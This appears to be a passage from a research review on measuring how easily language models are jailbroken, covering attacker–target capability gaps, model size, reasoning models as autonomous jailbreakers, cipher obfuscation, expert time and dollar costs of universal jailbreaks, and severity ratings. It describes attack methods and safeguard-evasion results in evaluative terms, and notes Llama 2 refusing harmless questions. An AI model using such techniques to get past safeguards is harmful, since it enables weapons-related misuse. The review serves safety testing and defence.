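*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) varied the attacker as well as the target. It used 22 open-weight models to attack 29 targets, from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3.

The team ran each attacker on the first 50 HarmBench requests, using four methods: PAIR, TAP, a persuasion attack called PAP, and Crescendo, which starts a harmless conversation and gradually steers it toward the harmful request. The results are best-of-*N* rates, with up to 25 attempts per request for each method. For each pair of models, the team kept the highest success rate among the four methods.

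Like Franco, the team used attacker models that would not refuse. It removed their refusals by fine-tuning them, mostly on about 1,500 harmful examples. The target models kept their safety training, and all received the cautious system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2.

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Panfilov and colleagues compared models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas. The attacking models' average success rate rose roughly linearly with their scores. The correlation was strongest for scores in the social sciences and related subjects, such as psychology, and the researchers speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion. However, models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so the differences between subjects are weak evidence about which skill matters.

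More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's capability score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and quickly above that. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well (*R*² = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit), but only after the researchers left out four early Llama models that were far more robust than the curve predicted.

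### The capability gap

To predict the result for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a small change in score can reflect a large change in ability. The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is.

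They then fitted a line for each target that relates the logit of the attack success rate to the gap. The median line, again without the four Llama models, is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 0.62, the line gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.49 | 51% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.90 | −1.71 | 2% |

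A model's measured robustness goes out of date as better attackers become available. The same line predicts that, against a target at 0.80, an attacker at 0.62 will succeed on about 9% of requests, one at 0.80 on 31%, and one at 0.90 on 65%. The strongest attacker in the study was Qwen2.5 72B, and anyone can now download much better models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

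They also use the line to forecast how well human testers will do, assuming a human would score 0.898 on the exam. They predict that a human would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model, but only about 11% against one that scored 0.95. This forecast is much less reliable than the results for model attackers. Near the top of the exam, a few questions have a large effect. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the gap by 0.75, while moving from 0.50 to 0.55 changes it by only 0.20. People also learn from one jailbreak to the next and share what they find, which an exam score doesn't measure. The researchers acknowledge that their four attacks don't cover everything a human might try.

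### What the fit can't separate

The four outliers are the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. Vicuna 7B was built on Llama 2, is the same size as Llama 2 7B and has almost the same exam score (0.22 and 0.21), but it is notably easier to jailbreak. Size and general capability can't explain that difference, so it must come from the later training.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, even when some questions were harmless, and that Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks similar to theirs. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Excluding these four models makes the trend clearer, but the *R*² of 0.83 then describes only the models that already followed it.

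The steep part of the curve is also hard to interpret because almost every target that scored well above the strongest attacker was a closed model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies invest heavily in safety training and may run filters on their interfaces. The drop in attack success therefore coincides with both an increase in target capability and a change from open-weight models to commercial services.

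To save money, the team also ran fewer attacks on the closed models, leaving out Crescendo and PAP and using TAP only with the strongest attackers. Crescendo and PAP did worse than the other two methods overall but better on the more robust targets, so they might have raised the success rates on closed models. Comparing the best of four methods on some targets with the best of one or two on others exaggerates the drop by an unknown amount.

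Some evidence supports the capability explanation. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for the Google and OpenAI models, which the researchers hadn't used to fit it. The curve for Llama 3 predicted lower attack success rates at the same capability gap, which the researchers attribute to stronger safeguards. Capability seems useful for predicting attack success, but how much protection it gives depends on the accompanying safety training.

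The general pattern also held on a second set of 50 requests, from the ClearHarm dataset, but every attacker succeeded more often there. The numbers in the table above therefore apply only to HarmBench and these attacks.

### Size within one model family

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences, because their developer usually trains them in a similar way. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models with 400 plain requests and with the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows eight of the models. The last column gives the share of replies to the jailbreak prompts that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer.

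| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |

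In both families, larger models were much more robust. This did not always hold across developers, as Phi-3.5-mini was considerably more robust than the much larger Mixtral.

The automated judge may have counted some of the unclear replies as successful attacks. As a worst case, Pal subtracts all of them from the success rates. The two smaller Qwen models then have almost the same rate (39.7% and 38.9%), while Qwen2.5 72B is still far lower at 11.2%. The Llama models' rates change similarly, to 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3%.

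The difference that remains after this check is between the small models and the 70-billion-parameter ones, which were tested under different conditions. Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a free cloud GPU and reached the large ones through a hosting service. The hosts used their own settings for choosing words and may have added filters. Pal acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of these conditions, and that running one model both ways would have helped.

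Other studies of single model families report conflicting results. According to Pal, HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within families, and another study found that the GCG suffix attack's success rate rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. *EasyJailbreak* (2024) reports that attacks succeeded slightly more often against the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna than against the 7-billion ones. In *JailBound* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma were each more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger models in their families.

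### Why medium-sized models can do worst

For a jailbreak to work, the model must understand the request, agree to help and give an answer that is actually harmful. The success rate is therefore roughly

Pr(understands) × Pr(complies, if it understands) × Pr(gives a useful answer, if it complies)

Greater capability raises the first and last of these probabilities, while effective safety training lowers the middle one. Suppose the three values are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 for a small model, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for a medium one, and 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0 for a large one. Multiplying each set gives success rates of 14%, 36% and 10%. The small model is the most likely to comply with requests it understands, but it looks safer than the medium one because it is less competent.

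These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this explains the *JailBound* results. But the effect should be strongest for ciphers and long, complicated prompts, which small models often can't follow, and weakest for simple role-play or a plain request. A lenient judge can also hide the effect by counting muddled answers as successes, so two studies of the same models could find opposite trends.

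### Larger models learn more from safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested size and safety training separately. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

Most of the experiments used classifiers instead of chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned each model for tasks such as recognising spam, then added a string of adversarial tokens to the input. An attack succeeded if it made the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. Using classifiers avoids having to judge harmful replies and allowed the researchers to test even tiny models, but the results apply only indirectly to refusals. The main attack, GCG, is also not a black-box attack.

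Size alone gave no reliable protection. When classifying film reviews, the smallest Pythia model failed under attack almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam classification, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

The results were more consistent for Qwen2.5's chat models, which had received safety training. For each model, Howe and colleagues tested the attack on StrongREJECT requests that the model had refused in their original form. The attack worked less often as model size increased. The smallest model had refused about 56% of the original requests and the largest 98%. The researchers think larger models resisted better because they learn more from each safety example.

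The researchers tested this idea on the classifiers with adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and then trains it on the attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round used more computing power. They also resisted attacks better when the adversarial text moved from the end of the input to a point shortly before the end. When it moved to the beginning, no model resisted reliably, whatever its size.

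Attackers still had an advantage at every size tested. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its own computing power to keep the same success rate. This gap shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but that is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Safety training also seems to be more effective in larger models, which helps explain why a very large model with little safety training can still be easy to break.

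### Reasoning models as attackers

Greater capability helps attackers too. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models a general instruction to extract harmful information from another model. These models planned and held conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models, without further human help.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of harmful requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest possible harm score. It is not the success rate of a typical conversation.

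As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give a maximally harmful reply on 90% of the requests, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Quite capable models can therefore be poor attackers, at least without the fine-tuning that Panfilov's team used.

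At least one attacker fully succeeded on 90% of the requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o, 33% against Llama 3.1 70B and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. In Pal's test with fixed jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more robust than Llama 3.1 70B (12.0% versus 17.4%), so a ranking based on fixed prompts may not apply to conversations. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the Llama model, but its size didn't protect it from an attacker that could respond to its output.

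Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on some of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the highest harm score. But DeepSeek-V3 is only one model, and it may differ from the reasoning models in other ways. Panfilov's attackers weren't reasoning models either, and many succeeded using search methods such as PAIR and TAP. Reasoning may mainly replace the instructions and software that other attackers need.

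Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that each new generation of models may be better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones, a problem they call "alignment regression". They showed that capable models can break other models' safeguards, but they didn't compare successive generations of attackers.

An attacker model doesn't always need to be capable in general. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. An exam score would greatly underestimate such attackers' ability to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues accept this limitation of exam scores but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

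### Obfuscation on small and frontier models

The most striking contrast between small and frontier models so far is in how they handle disguised requests. Niloy and Rahaman report a 62.3% success rate for obfuscation on seven small models. Franco reports 0.17% for static transformations on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Dividing the first figure by the second would suggest that the small models are more than 350 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. However, the two studies differ in almost every part of the test:

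| | Niloy and Rahaman | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Seven models from five developers, 3–14 billion parameters | Two models from Anthropic |
| Attempts | 50 prompts on each model, 350 in all | 7,826 requests in six forms, 46,956 on each model |
| Transformations | Base64, ROT13, number-for-letter spelling, pig Latin, separated characters, foreign languages | Base64, character ciphers, split requests, worked examples, a role-play persona, encyclopedia-style framing |
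| What counts as success | A harmful or partial answer | A harmful answer |
| Judge | Phi-4, reading the first 500 characters | A quick scoring model, then at least four of five large models |
| Filters | None | Probably Anthropic's own classifiers |

If only fully harmful answers count as successful attacks, the small models' rate drops from 62.3% to 7.1%, and its ratio to Opus 4.8's rate drops from more than 350 to about 40. Even then the comparison isn't fair, because the two studies judged replies so differently.

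The two studies also used different transformations. Three of Franco's six don't disguise the text of the request, and Niloy and Rahaman would have classed at least one of those three as role-play, where the success rate against their small models was much lower, at 14.0%. The requests also came from different lists, and neither study matched them for difficulty.

The two groups might not differ much on ciphers alone. In *Fail-Closed Alignment*, Base64 and ROT13 almost never worked on two of the same small models, possibly because the models couldn't decode the messages. Such models could become more vulnerable if developers made them better at decoding text without extending their safety training.

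Frontier models probably resist obfuscation better, especially the kinds that small models can read, but how much better is unknown. Niloy and Rahaman have published their prompts, so someone could run the 50 obfuscation prompts on current Claude models and have one panel judge both sets of replies. This would cost little and remove most of the differences in the table, though not the filters.

### An experiment that would isolate size

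Chang and colleagues ran the closest existing test. They gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pretrained on text from the same source, and tested them without filters. The larger models refused jailbreak prompts more often, with average failure-to-refuse rates of about 78%, 70% and 49% from smallest to largest. But even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and the test didn't measure whether the answers were harmful.

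A fuller version would take one model family from about 1 billion parameters to at least 70 billion and keep everything else as similar as possible:

1. Pretrain every size on the same data, with several random seeds for each size. Among Chang's 1-billion-parameter models, separate pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32% of the variation in the overall rate, and the order of the safety examples for another 19%. A single model per size could therefore give a misleading trend.
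2. Give every model the same safety examples in the same format.
3. Run all the models from their weights on the same hardware, with the same system prompt and word-selection settings, and without filters or extra compression.
4. Send the same base requests to every model, first unchanged and then with each attack, and allow the same number of attempts.
5. Include harmless messages in every cipher and format, to check whether the model can understand them.
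6. Have people label a sample of replies from each size, since a judge may make more mistakes on the muddled answers of small models.

Every target should face the same set of attackers, ranging from weak to strong. If larger models resisted only the weak attackers, that would support the capability-gap explanation.

Researchers would also have to decide what "the same safety training" means. Giving every model the same examples would measure the total effect of size, including any tendency of larger models to learn more from each example. Training each model until it refuses the same share of harmful requests made without a jailbreak would show whether size helps against attacks beyond its effect on ordinary refusals. Repeating both experiments with less and more safety training at each size would show whether a developer gains more from using a larger model or from giving a small one more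 safety training.

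## Expert time, attacker cost and severity

Success rates measure how often attacks work on a fixed list of requests. Testers can also measure how much expert time or money it takes to find an attack that works reliably, and how much harm the resulting answers could do. These measures are especially useful for well-protected models, where most attacks fail but an attacker may need only one that works.

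### Hours of expert work

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack developers' safeguards to look for universal jailbreaks, which AISI defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

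AISI compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert tried to get each one to comply with a high proportion of harmful requests about biology. The first took 10 minutes, because the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The often-quoted 40-fold increase comes from this comparison. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

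Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the two times measure somewhat different things. The seven hours include the whole discovery, but the 10 minutes leave out the work of whoever first found the public weakness. If nobody had published the first jailbreak, the gap might have been much smaller.

Luck could also explain part of the gap if each time comes from a single search, since an expert may find a working idea early or late. If the chance of success per minute stays constant throughout a search, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Real search times probably vary less than this assumption implies, but the observed ratio of 40 is still very rough.

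AISI's other timings show that safeguards haven't improved everywhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks broke some very recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. A model that resisted jailbreaks on biology for hours could be much easier to break on other subjects. Testers broke open-weight models quickly, about as fast as the less well-defended closed ones.

AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between exam scores and robustness, but they used automated attackers of limited ability. Human competitors may be less affected by how capable the target model is.

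Less is known about how long newer models take to break. Timm and colleagues report that the best safeguards have become much more robust than their predecessors, but they measure the difficulty of breaking them in dollars rather than time.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 are additions such as personas, encodings and follow-up questions. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team assembled 1,500 static attacks, drawing 1,000 combinations at random and having an experienced red teamer put together the other 500.

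The team then looked for universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so each attack had to pass three stages for a given model and domain:

1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72 requests, which made it universal.

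The early stages should reject few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
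| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. The costs in the table are for random search, so someone with this expert's experience could probably break Grok 4.5 for much less than $58.

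Repeating the request without a jailbreak was much less effective. The team sent each of the 360 requests ten times, and Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one, and Fable 5 on none.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is compatible with Franco's finding that 8.5% of tree searches on Opus 4.8 succeeded, because Franco counted any request on which the search eventually worked, while FAR.AI required one fixed technique to work on three-quarters of a domain.

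#### Why biology held up

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal for biology on any of the four models in the table. For Grok 4.5, $58 was the average cost of an attack that was universal in at least one domain, and most of the attacks found by random search worked in only one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, therefore incorrectly states that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

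Filters that block requests before the model begins to reply probably explain much of the biology result. All four developers' interfaces blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests this way. Gemini's interface blocked almost nothing in the other domains, where the model was also easy to break. But these filters can't fully explain strong results. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked few of the plain chemical requests, yet the model had no universal jailbreaks in that domain either, so its own refusals or some later filter must have stopped the attacks.

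FAR.AI's automated judge may also have missed some biology jailbreaks. It missed 20 of the 60 successful ones in the sample that people labelled. If it missed a third of successes for every technique, a technique that got harmful help on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge's mistakes can't be that evenly spread, because ten expert-chosen attacks passed the biology threshold on Grok 4.3, the previous version. But the absence of universal jailbreaks doesn't show that all four models were equally secure on biology.

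### How the dollar figures are calculated

Each average in the table is the money spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700.

Timm and colleagues also give a more elaborate estimate, because a real attacker would stop after finding one. It assumes that the attacker picks combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops any that fail on more than half. The attacker then tests each survivor on up to 103 requests in total to make sure it works reliably. The expected cost is

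cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (1/*w*) × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one query and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test. The share that pass both tests is *w*, so the attacker has to try 1/*w* combinations on average. The last term, *r*, is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working jailbreaks all depend on the same trick, they are closer to one weakness than ten, so an attacker will take longer to find one.

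Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, 2% pass both, and *r* is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination and tries 50 combinations. This costs 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 = $17.50 before the correction and about $26 after it.

With the team's real data, the estimates range by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with biology again the exception. An attacker who skipped the short test and fully tested every combination would pay about $700 to $1,000 on Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

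The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain because the simple average there is only $24. In the more elaborate estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. The exact dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on the method.

In one of the team's own checks, raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowered the estimated cost, although a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. The estimate fell because, under the formula, confirming a very high success rate takes fewer test queries. The ranking of the models didn't change in any of the team's checks, so it is a safer conclusion than any particular cost estimate.

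### What the price leaves out

The estimate covers what the attacker pays the target model's developer for queries. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's collection of techniques, the software to combine them, a set of test requests and a judge to score the replies. An attacker without these would have to build them or do the work by hand. But someone who already has a working jailbreak pays almost nothing to reuse it.

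The formula also leaves out account bans, which could end a random search before it succeeds. Timm and colleagues describe the figure as a relative comparison of difficulty for attackers without the toolkit, which seems the best way to read it.

A price change alters the dollar cost of an attack even if the safeguards stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced lower prices than for the 5.1 models. All else being equal, Fable 5.2 would look less secure by this measure, although an attacker would need just as many attempts. Reporting the number of queries as well would avoid this problem.

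The money spent on finding a jailbreak doesn't measure how useful the answers are. Nobody checked whether the replies that FAR.AI's judge counted as jailbreaks were correct.

### What a failed search can establish

A successful search puts an upper limit on how hard a system is to jailbreak. AISI's expert broke the second system in a little over seven hours, so an equally skilled person can do it in that time, and someone else might be faster. A failed search shows only that attackers who search in the same way would probably need more effort than the testers used.

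The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a standard calculation for tests with no successes. If a share *q* of all the possible combinations worked, the chance of missing them all in 1,000 random draws would be

(1 − *q*)^1000

This equals 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be almost that many universal jailbreaks.

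If 0.3% of the combinations did work, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, and the $14,000 is the estimated cost of that many tries. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong, because the limit applies to the average cost, and an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within 333 tries and spending less.

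The limit also can't distinguish the strongest models. FAR.AI gives the same biology figure, about $14,200, for all four models, although their developers charge different prices. This figure appears to be a shared ceiling for tests in which no attack succeeded, so the tie between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that they are equally hard to break.

No statistical limit covers attacks outside the pool. FAR.AI left out every method that adapts to the target's replies because of the cost, and Timm and colleagues note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An expert can also try an idea, read the reply and adjust, which random search can't do. At $200 an hour (an invented figure), the seven hours in AISI's comparison would cost $1,400, a tenth of the $14,000. AISI tested different and older models, so this isn't an estimate for Fable 5, but it shows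 how a skilled attacker could succeed at a cost below a limit calculated from random search.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. By the time the model returned on about 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its clean result applies to the model with the new classifier. Poireault's report gives no reason to think the earlier version would have done as well.

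Long human testing doesn't remove the uncertainty either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated method later broke defences that had survived such testing.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Companies and researchers often disagree about which jailbreaks matter. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch in June, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Researchers with good contacts at the companies have such disputes too. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, in FAR.AI's experience, laboratories listen to reports but contest their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problem.

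The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. It grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy, and the capabilities it gives an attacker (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 and decide what to fix first.

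Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity in July, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covered at the time. The draft isn't the Forum's scheme, but it gives a detailed example of how the same ideas can produce a rating. It uses four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
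| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique helps with | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
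| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public |

The total of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for example because there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

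Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today would be level 0, because attackers can already find the flaw with any security scanner.

This makes sense as a measure of what an attacker gains from a single jailbreak. But it also means that weak safeguards at one company lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at others, because a jailbreak on a well-protected model adds little if an easily broken model can already do the same work. Each company could then rate its own jailbreaks as minor by pointing to other companies' models, even if attackers use jailbreaks on all of them.

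The same success rate can be much more serious on one model than on another if a jailbreak gives the attacker more capable help. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic found to be far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits. Fable 5's filters send such requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who gets past them receives much more capable help than one who jailbreaks Opus 4.8 itself.

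Discoverability is similarly complicated because a jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores zero, while the same jailbreak gets the maximum score once it is public. Ratings therefore have to be updated as circumstances change. Adding the scores also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. A narrow technique that someone keeps secret could still do great damage, so reviewers may need to use their power to raise the level fairly often.

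The other measures in this section each cover part of such a rating. AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars mostly reflect how hard a technique is to obtain, and FAR.AI's 75% threshold tests breadth. None of these directly measures capability gain, which depends partly on whether the model remains as capable after being jailbroken.

### Abilities that survive a jailbreak

Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreaks often made models less capable, a loss that Nikolić and colleagues called the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. If the loss were large and permanent, it could somewhat reassure developers, because an attacker who defeated the safeguards would still get poor answers.

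Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested whether the loss persists in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice questions on science, mainly biology. Experienced red teamers had developed most of the jailbreaks while attacking real safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. Of the 28, 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, since a real attacker would also look for the best one. They then calculated

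relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still did better on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak the stronger model than to use an unguarded copy of the weaker one.

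Much of the improvement comes from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read enciphered questions that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Every model except Haiku 4.5 lost less than a tenth of its accuracy under jailbreaks that don't use ciphers. Older models were less able to follow complicated prompts and so lost more accuracy, which helps to reconcile the study with the earlier results. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability, which suggests that the change isn't limited to Claude.

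Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder work. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks also caused larger losses. In a preliminary experiment, the average loss on a task with many steps was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training. The experiment covered only some of the jailbreaks, but such a task may be a better guide to complicated misuse than an exam.

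The multiple-choice format also makes the losses look smaller than they are. Guessing alone gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so if a model's normal accuracy were 80%, the measured loss could hardly exceed 69% of that accuracy. This affects Haiku 4.5 more than Opus 4.6, so the true difference between weak and strong models is probably larger than reported.

For most of the jailbreaks, avoiding the filters was harder than preserving the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology requests with each jailbreak and checked the conversations with Anthropic's latest classifier. The classifier caught most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got past it on 52% to 92% of requests but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An attacker may therefore have to accept worse answers to avoid detection, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not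 to count on this when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

### Tests of the newest models

Developers report their own jailbreak tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks of high or medium severity. The strength of this evidence also depends on how long and how skilfully people searched.

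Fable 5.2 followed in November, with the same split between public and restricted versions as its predecessors. Anthropic offers it to everyone with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, for work in those fields. Jailbreak test results for Fable 5.2 therefore apply only to the public version's safeguards, not to Mythos 5.2.

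Independent tests allow a more direct comparison between companies. Gray Swan reports that a single attack has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are for one attempt, so they don't show how well either model would withstand a persistent attacker, and Astra may not cost four times as much as Neon to break.
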